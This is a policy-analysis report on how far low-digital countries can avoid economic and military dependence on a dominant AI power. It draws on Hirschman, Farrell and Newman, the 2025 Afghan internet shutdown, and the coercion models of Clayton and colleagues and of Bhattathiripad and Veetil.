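# How far countries with little digital technology can avoid dependence on a dominant AI power

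## What dependence on a dominant AI power means

A country can depend on a leading AI power even if it uses very little AI or other digital technology. In a state where most families farm, shops take cash and ministries keep their records on paper, few people would notice if a foreign government cut off cloud services and chatbots. But that government might still be able to stop the state's banks from paying for imports, delay its supplies of diesel and insulin, shut its coffee out of a major market, or refuse spare parts for its few military aircraft. It could also send its own military aircraft against the state. A leading AI power's leverage over such a country therefore depends on trade, money and force at least as much as on computers.

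An AI-dominant power is a state whose lead in AI gives it an economic or military superiority that others cannot soon contest. Having the best models is not enough, since rivals may have models nearly as good, or the leader may be slow to turn its models into wealth and weapons. A low-digital country is one whose households, firms and government do little of their work with digital technology.

Dependence is the loss a country would suffer if a relationship were cut, even with the best substitutes it could find. Suppose a country buys all its diesel from one supplier and could get the same diesel elsewhere for a fifth more, after two months of shortage. Its dependence is the extra cost plus the damage from the shortage, not the whole fuel bill. Dependence gives the supplier leverage when the supplier would lose less from the break than the buyer.

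A channel is a kind of link, such as payments, supplies, transport or military ties, through which one state can impose a loss on another. Residual exposure is the dependence that remains when a country uses no digital services from the leading power. For a country with little digital technology, this may be nearly all of its dependence.

### Dependence and vulnerability to attack

A country can be vulnerable to attack by the leading power even if the two have no relationship. A missile can hit a port whether or not they trade. A country that stops trading with the leading power leaves it nothing to cut off, but remains just as exposed to attack. Isolation could even make an attack more likely, because an attacker that does no business in the country has less to lose there.

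Cyberattacks and naval blockades are hard to classify as purely a matter of dependence or of military threat. A cyberattack needs a digital target, so a country with little digital technology is safer from it. A state can blockade a country it has no ties with, but the harm depends on how much the target imports from all countries. A country that grows its own food can hold out longer. An assessor therefore has to treat the decision to blockade as a military matter and the resulting loss as a matter of supplies.

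The word "vulnerability" can mislead readers who go on to the academic literature. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence set the terms for much of that literature, used it for the harm a country still suffers after it has adjusted to a broken tie. That is close to what "dependence" means in this report, and it does not refer to the risk of military attack.

### Hirschman's argument about trade

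In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic account of how one country's dependence gives another country power over it. Both sides gain from trade, but either government can stop it at its own border, ending the gains for both. The side that could more easily do without the trade therefore has more influence.

The same trade can matter far more to a small country than to a large one. Suppose a small country sells $1 billion of goods a year to a large one, and that this is half of its exports. If the large country imports $2 trillion of goods a year, the trade is only 0.05 percent of its imports. An embargo that barely affected the large country would be a national emergency for the small one. The difficulty of switching also matters. Coffee trees take years to grow, and a farmer who loses the coffee buyer cannot sell wheat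 next season. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with the farming countries of southeastern Europe, which Germany drew in partly by paying well for their crops. Better terms from a large partner can thus deepen dependence, because the small partner has more to lose when they end.

Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. He paired it with a "supply effect", which the economic historian Barry Eichengreen describes in a column on interest.co.nz. A state can also use trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases toward reliable partners, which makes it harder to pressure. Eichengreen points out that international finance had largely shut down when Hirschman was writing, but since 1945 it has become a major channel for this kind of pressure, as Russia found after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

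Hirschman (2009) later found fault with the theory in *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay first published in 1978. He argued that the imbalance in trade tends to produce an opposite imbalance in attention. The small country thinks about the relationship constantly and looks for ways out, while the large one has many other concerns. This qualifies the theory, but the extra attention helps only a country that has somewhere else to turn.

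A small country can be dependent in this way without owning a computer. The textbook case is a state that sells one crop to one buyer, and such a state may well have little digital technology.

### Chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman's argument is about pairs of countries, but countries now exert much of their pressure on each other through networks that most of them share. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

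Farrell and Newman (2019) explain that banks, shippers and internet firms prefer to join the system that most others already use, so traffic comes to run through a few hubs. This can happen without anyone planning it for political ends. SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, began as a cooperative of European and American banks that wanted something faster than telex and did not want to rely on a competitor's system. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Once a hub is that large, leaving it makes little sense unless everyone else leaves too.

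A state with legal authority over a hub can close it to a particular user. A hub is a chokepoint when others in the network must pass through it and one state can close it. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear program, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, and Iran's main financial institutions, including the central bank, lost their ordinary route to the international payment system. Getting the ban lifted then became one of Iran's chief demands in the nuclear talks. This is linkage, the use of leverage in one channel (payments) to obtain a concession in another (weapons).

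A state can also use a hub to watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, which kept a copy in a data center in Virginia, and searched them for terrorist financing. The program stayed secret for years. Such surveillance takes nothing away from the watched country, so it does not count as dependence in itself, but it shows the watching state where cutting off access would hurt most and which third countries the target relies on.

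A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, and where two jurisdictions share control, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman doubted that the United States could easily have compelled SWIFT to act in 2012 against united European opposition. An assessment therefore has to consider the coalition, meaning the leading power and the states that would join it in withholding goods or services. But the leading power can sometimes succeed without partners. In 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and threatened new penalties, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite EU objections.

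Farrell and Newman largely exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network to change hands. Rice and fuel oil often fit that description, and for a low-digital country that imports them, Hirschman's simpler test of substitutes is the better guide. But the country usually has to pay for rice in foreign currency through a bank abroad, and the rice may have to travel on an insured ship, so a country with many possible suppliers can still have only one practical way to pay them.

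History suggests that a country that controls a hub can use it against countries with little technology too. Farrell and Newman draw on historians of the period before the First World War, when Britain was the center of the world's shipping insurance, trade finance and undersea telegraph cables. An ordinary importer could depend on these services without owning the ledgers or copper wire behind them. British planners could see where strategic goods were going and drew up extensive plans to disrupt their adversaries' economies by cutting off the services. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

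The United States is no longer the only country with this kind of power. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* argued in 2025 that other states now have chokepoints too, and that the United States has become a target of them as well as a user. The clearest case is China's hold on rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes how the Trump administration eased its own threats to keep those supplies coming. A small country therefore has a second great power to turn to, but that power can also put pressure on it.

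### The AI lead in late 2026

The United States is the obvious candidate for a dominant AI power. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

More recent figures show a similar gap. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared models on a common scale as of December 3, 2026. Anyone may download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A public American model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. So a government that wanted the strongest model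 it could run without anyone's permission would have downloaded a Chinese one.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the Chinese lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. A Bloomberg Intelligence analysis is the outlier. It found China's best model only 3 percent behind, a record low, as The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October. That figure comes from one benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A point gap on one test is hard to convert into months, and only three of the test's top 15 models were Chinese. On a broader index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading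 American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, after a change of method that disadvantaged Chinese models. The estimates in months deserve more weight than either set of scores.

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. 80,000 Hours gives the United States roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for its limited supply of advanced chips and memory. Chinese labs have kept close partly by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter controls on chips and on copying could widen the present gap in models to nine months.

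A lead of three to seven months in public models is hard to call dominance, because rivals could soon contest it. It could become dominance if AI speeds up AI research and the lead compounds, and American labs may already have stronger models in private. According to Farrell, Biden administration officials made a similar bet when they restricted chip sales to China, expecting that whoever first built AI of general human ability would gain a lasting advantage. Farrell doubted in 2025 that such AI was close, but models have improved a great deal since then, so those doubts now carry less weight than the evidence about how quickly rivals follow. A single dominant AI power is for now a scenario to test. An assessor should also test the case in which China remains a usable alternative supplier, because how far a small country can avoid dependence may differ completely between the two.

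### The digital channel, and the order of the assessment

A dominant AI power can apply pressure most directly by withholding chips, cloud computing and access to AI models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns of dependency risks because a small number of companies in a few economies control all three. This may be the largest channel of pressure on a country that uses them heavily. A country with little digital technology would lose little of its present output, but it would forgo benefits that the World Bank thinks could be large, such as medical screening and advice to farmers over basic phones. Those forgone benefits count against staying out of AI and matter for the later choice between remedies. Otherwise, the digital channel can be set aside, provided the country really uses as little digital technology as it appears to.

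An assessor should check that proviso first, since a cash economy may still rely on computers at its customs house and central bank. The assessor should then estimate how much harm a break would cause in each remaining channel, starting with financial links, then supplies and transport, then military ties. These estimates reflect the present AI lead and would need adjusting for a wider one. The last questions are whether the leading power would use its leverage, and which ways of reducing the exposure have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks.

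## Checking how little a country really relies on digital technology

A country may have very few internet users and still need computers to pay its soldiers and clear its imports. An assessor should therefore check separately how much people and firms use digital technology and whether the state and its essential services could keep working without it. Published statistics are fairly good on everyday use but poor on how the state operates.

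### The usual indicators

The most familiar indicator is the share of people who use the internet. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, puts it at 76 percent worldwide but only 32 percent in low-income countries, though 57 percent of people aged ten and over in those countries own a mobile phone (ITU, 2026). For 2025, it put internet use at 36 percent in Africa and 34 percent in the least developed countries, a UN category that includes most of the poorest states (ITU, 2025).

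These estimates are rough. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at only 23 percent, as Developing Telecoms reported. ITU revises its past estimates when better data come in, so part of the jump to 32 percent may be revision rather than growth. The share also counts only people, so it stays the same if a central bank moves all its transfers onto a computer network. The share can overstate use too, since a mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries about a sixth as much data as one in a rich country.

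Digital payments are a better guide to how an economy works. In its latest survey, the World Bank found that 61 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies made or received one, up 27 percentage points since 2014. A country far below that level probably runs mostly on cash, but people who use only cash often get it from a bank or a money changer with a computer. The data are also sparsest for the countries where an assessor needs them most. The World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025) has pages for individual countries, but none for Somalia or South Sudan.

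The standard measure for government services is the UN's E-Government Development Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines online services, telecommunications and the population's education and skills. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan ranked as the least developed in e-government among Central Asia's nations* lists the lowest scores in 2024 as Somalia's 0.15, South Sudan's 0.12 and the Central African Republic's 0.09. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) puts the 2026 world average at 0.6675, with ten countries still in the lowest group. The least developed countries raised their average by 16 percent in two years, so a 2024 score may already be out of date.

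A low score can also mean a country has lost services it used to have. Seven countries dropped into a lower group between 2024 and 2026, according to Xinhua. War can knock out a ministry's website and the phone masts around it while the ministry still pays its staff by bank transfer. The index mostly covers what a government offers to the public, so it can miss the systems officials use internally.

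AI use is the newest and weakest indicator. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, based on data from Microsoft's own products and adjusted for internet access and other companies' devices. ETN's Finnish-language article *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* gives the estimates for the second quarter of 2026 as 16.2 percent in the Global South and 28.8 percent in the Global North. Microsoft lists some economies as having insufficient data. Its count also leaves out some newer AI services. Microsoft expects a wider count to raise China's figure in particular, so the current count may also miss people elsewhere who use Chinese models. The measure also does not cover AI that foreigners use in their dealings with a country, such as AI that a foreign bank uses to screen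 transfers to that country.

### Digital systems in a cash economy

Embedded digital reliance means dependence on digital systems within activities that look non-digital. Suppose a farmer who owns no phone sells coffee and buys fertilizer for cash. Every survey counts the farmer as offline. But the importer paid for the fertilizer by bank transfer, the ship carrying it navigated by satellite, and a port clerk had to enter the cargo in a customs database to release it, so the farmer gets no fertilizer if the database fails.

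National averages can hide this reliance completely, because a country needs only a few such systems. It may have one customs database, one network linking its banks and two or three phone companies. A few thousand people may operate them, too few to noticeably affect the share of the population online.

Governments also seem to computerize their own offices before they serve the public online. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index covers both internal government systems and public websites. The Living Library's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* reports advances in core systems and customs services, while tools for citizens to engage with government remain the least developed. Similarly, 77.5 percent of the public services assessed in the 2026 UN survey were at least partly digital but only 27.4 percent were fully online, according to Biometric Update's *Kazakhstan enters UN’s top digital government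 tier as AI raises the stakes*. About half were therefore only partly digital. In such a service, a citizen may hand in a paper form without seeing a clerk type it into a computer.

The GovTech index is the best published starting point for checking how much a government relies on digital technology, but it uses governments' own answers for 158 economies and public information for the other 39. Among those 39, a government that publishes little may look less digital than it is.

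### The Afghan shutdown of 2025

A better test is to see what stops working when digital systems are shut down. Such a test occurred in Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries, in autumn 2025, when the Taliban government cut off the country's telecommunications.

The cuts began on September 15 in Balkh province, where officials announced that the Taliban's leader had suspended fiber-optic internet to "prevent vice". *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that they spread to as many as 15 provinces, though mobile service mostly survived. A few days later the authorities in Kandahar restored some direct links, including those of banks, customs offices and the agency that issues identity cards, before the general public's. The government that had ordered the cut evidently could not do without these offices for long.

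At 5 p.m. on September 29 the authorities cut the fiber network across Afghanistan. For 48 hours people had no internet, mobile calls or text messages. The Record's *Afghanistan plunged into nationwide internet blackout, disrupting air travel, medical care* quotes the UN's humanitarian coordinator saying that even landlines were down. Afterward the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces and published their accounts in *Out of reach* (2025).

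Almost at once, cash machines stopped working, nearly all banks closed, and money transfers within the country and from abroad halted. Money changers also had to close because they used an online system to get exchange rates and process payments, even though their trade may seem to need only banknotes and a ledger. Many Afghans live partly on remittances, money that relatives send from abroad. One man had to delay his wife's medical treatment because his relatives in Iran could not send the money for it.

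Trade and travel stalled as well. Customs officers needed the internet to process entry and exit records, and a businessperson at the Zaranj crossing described hundreds of trucks held up entering from Iran. Airlines canceled flights, and The Record cites a BBC report that Kabul's airport was nearly deserted. Passport and identity card offices could not process applications because they depended on a central database.

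The worst harm was in health care. At a hospital in Laghman province, the ambulance had broken down, and staff could not call for another to transfer a pregnant woman who was bleeding heavily. Her baby died. A health worker in Zabul said three children died because the hospital could not reach their families to ask them to fetch blood. A doctor in Badghis said five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in doctors. In Mazar-e-Sharif, an X-ray machine broke down, and staff could not reach the technician in Pakistan who normally helped repair it.

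Aid agencies were helping earthquake survivors and large numbers of Afghans returning from Pakistan. Their fingerprint and face registration failed, so they registered people by hand. Then they ran out of cash to hand out because the banks were shut, and the border camps became overcrowded.

Some older methods kept working. Police used high-frequency radios and sent messengers on motorcycles. Television and FM stations that did not transmit over the internet stayed on the air, though one radio station filled the time with old programs. The UN switched to radios and satellite links. Hospitals registered patients on paper, which was slow. Some business owners went to the border and bought Iranian SIM cards, which is possible only if a neighboring country is outside the coalition. Small traders often got by at a cost. One dairy seller normally dealt with the shops she supplied by phone or internet.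 She took a taxi to them instead and broke even.

This is strong evidence of embedded reliance but weaker evidence of what a foreign power could do. The Afghan government controlled the network and could cut everything, including calls between neighboring villages. A foreign government that withdrew cloud services or international bandwidth might leave those calls working. This difference matters for the deaths, because staff at all three hospitals needed to reach someone inside the country, and an ordinary phone call would have been enough. The failures at banks and customs are more relevant to foreign pressure, but the result would still depend on where the servers were and who maintained them.

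The government could also end the cut whenever it chose, and did so after two days. A foreign power might keep one in place for months, long enough for stocks of medicine and banknotes to run out, but also for people to adapt. The first two days are a poor measure of dependence because people need longer than that to find the best substitutes. The shutdown came without public warning at the end of the month, when salaries were due, and Afghan banks were already weak after foreign governments froze the central bank's reserves. These conditions probably made the first two days worse than they would be in a country with time to prepare.

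Finally, UNAMA interviewed people the shutdown had affected, not a random sample. The interviews establish that particular things stopped, and why, but they don't provide a total for deaths or economic losses.

### Questions to ask about each system

An assessor can look for the same weak points elsewhere by asking who runs each important system, where they run it from, and what people could use instead if it stopped. A company based in the leading power or one of its partners may have to obey an order to end its service. Servers abroad are subject to another country's laws, and even a server in the country's own capital can become useless if a foreign supplier ends the software license. The last question matters most, because a good substitute makes the loss small whoever the supplier is.

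| System | Who runs it, and from where? | What works if it stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers and cash machines | Whose software holds the account balances, and where are the servers? | Can branches pay out cash from printed records, and how long would the banknotes last? |
| Money changers and mobile money | Which network do they use to agree rates and settle debts? | Can they trade by phone or radio, or only face to face? |
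| Customs clearance | Who hosts the database, and who can repair it? | Can officers legally release a truck or container on paper? |
| Airports and air traffic | Who supplies flight plans, weather data and navigation signals? | Can controllers work by radio alone, and would foreign airlines still fly in? |
| Telecommunications | Who owns and maintains the networks, and which countries do the cables cross? | Do domestic calls work when the international links are down? |
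| Hospitals | Who repairs the machines and reads the scans? | Can staff summon doctors, blood and ambulances without phones? |
| Identity records and state payroll | Where is the main copy, and who has the passwords? | Is there a recent copy on paper or on a disconnected computer? |
| Aid delivery | Which agency holds the list of recipients, and whose software does it use? | Can staff register people by hand and give out food or cash? |

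Officials are more likely to learn how much a country relies on digital technology from contracts and technicians than from any index. They may also overestimate how well their paper procedures would work, especially if the clerks who once used them have retired. A ministry can test this by switching a system off for a day, with warning, and measuring how much of the usual work gets done.

### Whether less wired countries are safer from cyberattack

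Hidden digital systems seem to be a weakness that countries with little digital technology share with everyone else. Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, and Robert Knake argued in *Cyber War* (2010) that such countries are still better off because an attacker has less to hit. They scored five countries on cyber offense, defense and lack of dependence on computer networks. North Korea scored 9 for lack of dependence, and the United States scored 2. North Korea also had the highest total, despite having the lowest offense score.

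Having little digital technology does protect much of a country from cyberattacks. Nobody can hack a paper land register or a hand pump. A cyberattack that stopped card payments would severely disrupt shops in Sweden but hardly affect a village market in South Sudan. A poor, mostly offline country would almost certainly lose less money from such attacks than a rich, highly digital one.

The argument is much weaker for the few digital systems that such a country does have. North Korea's high defense score was due in large part to how easily it could disconnect from the outside world. But the Afghan shutdown suggests that a state whose banks and customs posts use the network may, by disconnecting, do itself much of the damage it feared from an attacker. And where one database serves every border crossing, an attacker can disrupt them all by breaking that database.

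Cheap AI has also made it less safe for a country to rely on being an unattractive target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said these were familiar kinds of attack, carried out faster, more cheaply and more persistently. A criminal has little reason to spend weeks of skilled work attacking a poor country's payroll office, but may try it if software can do most of the work. A leading AI power would have better tools than criminals do.

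The agency added that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is much more reassuring for a bank in London than for a ministry with old software, no recent backup and one technician, where damage that a richer government would repair in days could last for months. The British warning undermines the idea that having few computers is enough protection, though it is not evidence that attackers have turned to the poorest states, and the autumn's figures may be a poor guide to attacks on them. Having few computers limits how much of the country an attack can reach, but how long the damage lasts depends on backups and trained staff.

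### A rule for classing a country

An assessor can class a country as low-digital in use if fewer than half of its adults are online and fewer than half make or receive digital payments. The threshold of half is a judgment, and an assessor may change it, preferably before looking at the country's figures. The assessor can use the e-government score and the estimate of AI use to support the finding, but should not base it on them.

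A country is low-digital in state functions if staff could do the essential work of every system in the table by hand for a month. A month, unlike two days, is long enough for salaries to fall due and hospital stocks to run down. A system the country does not have passes the test automatically.

If a country passes both tests, the assessor can set the digital channel aside and go on to payments, supplies and military ties. If it is low-digital only in use, as many poor countries probably are, the assessor can ignore the loss of chatbots and consumer apps but must still assess each system that failed as part of the channel it serves. Bank software counts as a financial link, for example, and air traffic control as a transport link. In the reverse case, where people pay by phone but ministries work on paper, the digital channel matters mainly through households and firms. A country that fails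 both tests is not low-digital and needs a full assessment of its digital services.

Afghanistan in 2025 would have failed the test for state functions on banking, customs and identity records, no matter how few of its people were online. Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic have very low e-government scores, which suggest low everyday use of digital technology but do not show how their banks, ports and airports work. If an assessor cannot find out who runs a system or what would replace it, it is safer to assume that the system is digital and has no backup.

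## Measuring what a break in relations would cost

After working out which of a country's systems are really digital, an assessor still has to estimate what the country would lose if each of its other ties were cut. Two recent economic models offer ways to do this. One estimates what a country's producers would lose if the leading power withheld what it sells them and they had time to find the best replacements. The other simulates a complete break in trade in the short run, when buyers and sellers can turn only to partners they already have. Both leave out things that matter a great deal to poor countries, and their data are weakest for the poorest. They are still better guides than the value of trade alone, because a country may spend very little on something it cannot replace.

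### The loss from withheld supplies

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure a leading power's hold over a country by what the country's producers would lose if the leader withheld the goods and services it controls. They reason that a threat works only if giving in costs less than being cut off, so this loss limits what the leader can demand. If a cut-off would cost a country 500 million dollars, its government might accept a demand that cost it 400 million but should refuse one that cost 600 million. They showed in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) that the leader gets the most out of its position by threatening several ties at once, so the measure adds the loss from finance to the loss from everything else.

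In the model, producers buy finance, which includes payment services and insurance, and a bundle of all other goods and services ("goods" for short). They buy some of each at home and some from many foreign countries. When the leader withdraws, producers have to make do with the remaining foreign suppliers, which raises the effective price of foreign supplies. They then turn to home suppliers as far as those are any use. Their costs still rise and their profits fall. For one target country and one leader, the loss is

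$$\text{Power}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}\Omega_G\,\frac{1}{1-\varsigma_G}\,\log\left(1-\Omega_{GR}+\Omega_{GR}\,(1-\omega_G)^{\frac{\varsigma_G-1}{\sigma_G-1}}\right)$$

The sum has one term for finance and one for goods, and the logarithm is the natural one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | The sector | Finance or goods |
| $\Omega_G$ | Share of producers' spending that goes to the sector | From trade and production data |
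| $\Omega_{GR}$ | Share of the sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers | From the same data |
| $\omega_G$ | Share of that foreign spending that the leader controls | From the same data |
| $\sigma_G$ | Ease of switching between foreign suppliers | 6 for goods, 1.78 for finance |
| $\varsigma_G$ | Ease of switching between home and foreign suppliers | 3 for goods, 0.89 for finance |
| $\beta$ | How well output keeps pace as producers use more inputs (1 would mean fully) | 0.8 |

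The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers switch between suppliers. At a value of 6, if one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers cut their purchases from it by about 6 percent relative to the other. At 1.78, they cut them by less than 2 percent. Below 1, buyers switch so little that they spend more on whatever has become more expensive.

Clayton and colleagues took the value for goods from earlier trade research. For finance, they averaged published estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance, giving more weight to financial services. For switching between home and foreign suppliers, they halved both values, because a local bank is usually a worse replacement for a foreign bank than another foreign bank is.

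### An invented country

Suppose a small country's producers spend 5 percent of their budget on finance and 95 percent on goods, and buy 30 percent of each abroad. The leading power and its partners control 90 percent of the foreign finance but only 10 percent of the foreign goods.

| Step | Finance | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Share of foreign supply that remains | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Raise it to the power $(\varsigma_G-1)/(\sigma_G-1)$ | $0.1^{-0.141}=1.384$ | $0.9^{0.4}=0.9587$ |
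| Multiply by 0.3 and add 0.7 for home supplies | 1.1151 | 0.9876 |
| Take the logarithm | 0.1089 | −0.01246 |
| Multiply by $1/(1-\varsigma_G)$ | × 9.09 = 0.990 | × −0.5 = 0.00623 |
| Multiply by the sector's share of spending | × 0.05 = 0.0495 | × 0.95 = 0.00592 |
| Multiply by $\beta/(1-\beta)=4$ | 0.198 | 0.0237 |

The losses are about 19.8 log points for finance and 2.4 for goods. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, which is roughly 1 percent when the change is small.

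The intermediate value of 0.990 for finance means that finance as a whole, home and foreign together, becomes about 2.7 times as expensive. Because finance is only a twentieth of spending, this raises producers' total costs by about 5 percent. Goods become only 0.6 percent more expensive.

These figures are losses of producers' profits. In the simplest version of the model, profits are a fifth of national income, and the leader cannot reduce the other four fifths, which go to workers and owners of land and capital. Multiplying the figures by 0.2 gives losses of roughly 4.0 percent of national income from finance and 0.5 percent from goods. Log points overstate large losses a little, so the exact total is nearer 4.0 percent than 4.5. The true loss could be higher, because a real cut-off would probably also put people out of work, which the model rules out.

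Finance causes almost nine tenths of this country's loss, partly because the coalition controls so much of it. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that finance is hard to replace. If the two switching values for finance were 3 and 1.5 instead of 1.78 and 0.89, the financial loss would drop from 19.8 log points to 5.6, or about 1.1 percent of income. Clayton and colleagues describe the estimates of these values as noisy and find the same sensitivity in their own results, so an assessor should show the financial loss as a range.

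### Why the last few percent of control matter most

The leader's power depends on how much supply it leaves for others to provide. A leader that goes from controlling 50 percent of foreign supply to controlling 60 percent cuts the rest by a fifth. Going from 80 to 90 percent cuts the rest in half, and so does going from 98 to 99. In the model, the price of foreign supplies is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega_G}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma_G-1}}$$

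which rises without limit as control approaches 100 percent. With the values above, it gives these results:

| Share the leader controls | Price of foreign finance multiplied by | Price of foreign goods multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 370 | 2.51 |

The figures measure how badly off a buyer would be with only the remaining foreign suppliers, before turning to domestic ones. They don't mean that anyone would pay 19 times the usual bank fee. The figures rise much faster for finance because its suppliers are harder to replace.

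Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure if an alternative supplier has even a tenth of the market. The new supplier does not gain equal power over the country, because its small share makes it easy to replace. A very small change in who supplies something may therefore be the best opportunity to reduce exposure.

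Clayton and colleagues use Russia as their example. After being sanctioned for seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own system for bank messages. By one set of figures, the American coalition's share of Russia's foreign finance fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent. Russia also spent less on foreign finance altogether, and Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over it roughly halved. But the trade data on Russian finance are poor, and by another set of figures the coalition's share hardly changed, so the case illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

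### The leader alone and the leader with partners

Clayton and colleagues applied the formula to real countries, using data for 2019. They found that American power comes disproportionately from finance, which averages about 5 percent of countries' spending, while almost all Chinese power comes from manufactured goods. Even so, finance contributes more than goods to the American coalition's power over only one of the 25 large importers they list, the United Arab Emirates.

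They also ran every calculation twice, first for each leader alone and then for a coalition. Their American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and several smaller allies. Their Chinese one consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. Nigeria is one of the poorer countries in their lists, and its producers would lose the following, in log points of profit:

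| Who withholds supplies | Loss from goods | Loss from finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| American coalition | 4.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| China alone | 2.0 | 0.03 | 2.0 |
| Chinese coalition | 2.1 | 0.03 | 2.2 |

China alone has more power over Nigeria than the United States alone, but the United States and its allies together have almost three times as much as China, because the allies sell Nigeria far more than the United States does. The number of allies that would join a cut-off is therefore at least as important as which country leads in AI. The coalition figures assume that every member joins and stays in, so they are closer to a maximum than a forecast. They could still rise if a financial center outside the coalition, most obviously Singapore, joined it. Singapore would add a good deal because power rises steeply near full control.

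Multiplying by 0.2 puts the American coalition's power over Nigeria at about 1.2 percent of income, a quarter of it from finance. The invented country is therefore an extreme case, which is useful for showing how a financial chokepoint works but does not represent a typical country.

### Simulated breaks between pairs of countries

In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), two economists at the Indian Institute of Management Kozhikode, estimate what both sides lose when two countries stop trading. They use a table of what industries bought from one another in 2022, covering 50 industries in each of 80 economies. They simulated cutting trade in both directions between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies, one pair at a time.

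Suppose a break bars trade worth $100 million. In the model, $10 million of it continues anyway, because some trade gets around any ban. Buyers and sellers redirect 70 percent of the other $90 million to partners they already have, and the remaining $27 million is lost. Prices stay fixed, so buyers cannot outbid each other for scarce coal. Suppliers instead ration what they have, roughly in proportion to what each customer bought before.

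The model also treats inputs as complements, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. If a bakery loses half its flour, and flour and fuel each made up half of its inputs by value, it still has 75 percent of its inputs by value. But in the model it can bake only as much as it would with 67 percent of both. The bakery then delivers less to its customers and orders less from its other suppliers, and the shortage spreads to other industries and countries. The model repeats the calculation until every producer's output matches the inputs it can get.

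Bhattathiripad and Veetil express each country's loss from a break as a percentage of its gross economic activity, which counts everything its industries produce, including goods that other industries use up. In the median pair of countries, one side's percentage loss is 4.4 times the other's, and only about one pair in seven is close to balanced. The United States would lose the smaller percentage in all 79 of its relationships, and China would in all of its own except the one with the United States. If Canada and the United States broke off relations, Canada would lose 9.3 percent of its activity and the United States would lose 1.0 percent.

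For the poorer countries with large losses, the most damaging break would usually be with a country other than the United States. The Democratic Republic of the Congo would lose 8.9 percent of its economic activity in a break with China, which buys its copper and cobalt and supplies much of what its mines use. Cambodia would lose 7.6 percent and Angola 5.0 percent, also in a break with China. Laos would lose 7.6 percent in a break with Thailand. If the United States became the dominant AI power, it could use Laos's largest trade tie only with Thailand's cooperation, so Laos's exposure would be indirect, meaning that it runs through a third country. If China became the dominant power, it could use its ties with the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Cambodia directly.

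An assessor learns more about a low-digital country from its own percentage loss than from the ratio between the two sides' losses. In the median pair, the dollar losses differ by a factor of only 1.3, but one economy is about five times the size of the other. As Hirschman's argument implies, the larger economy is the stronger side in 94 percent of pairs, so a low-digital country facing a dominant AI power will almost always be the weaker side.

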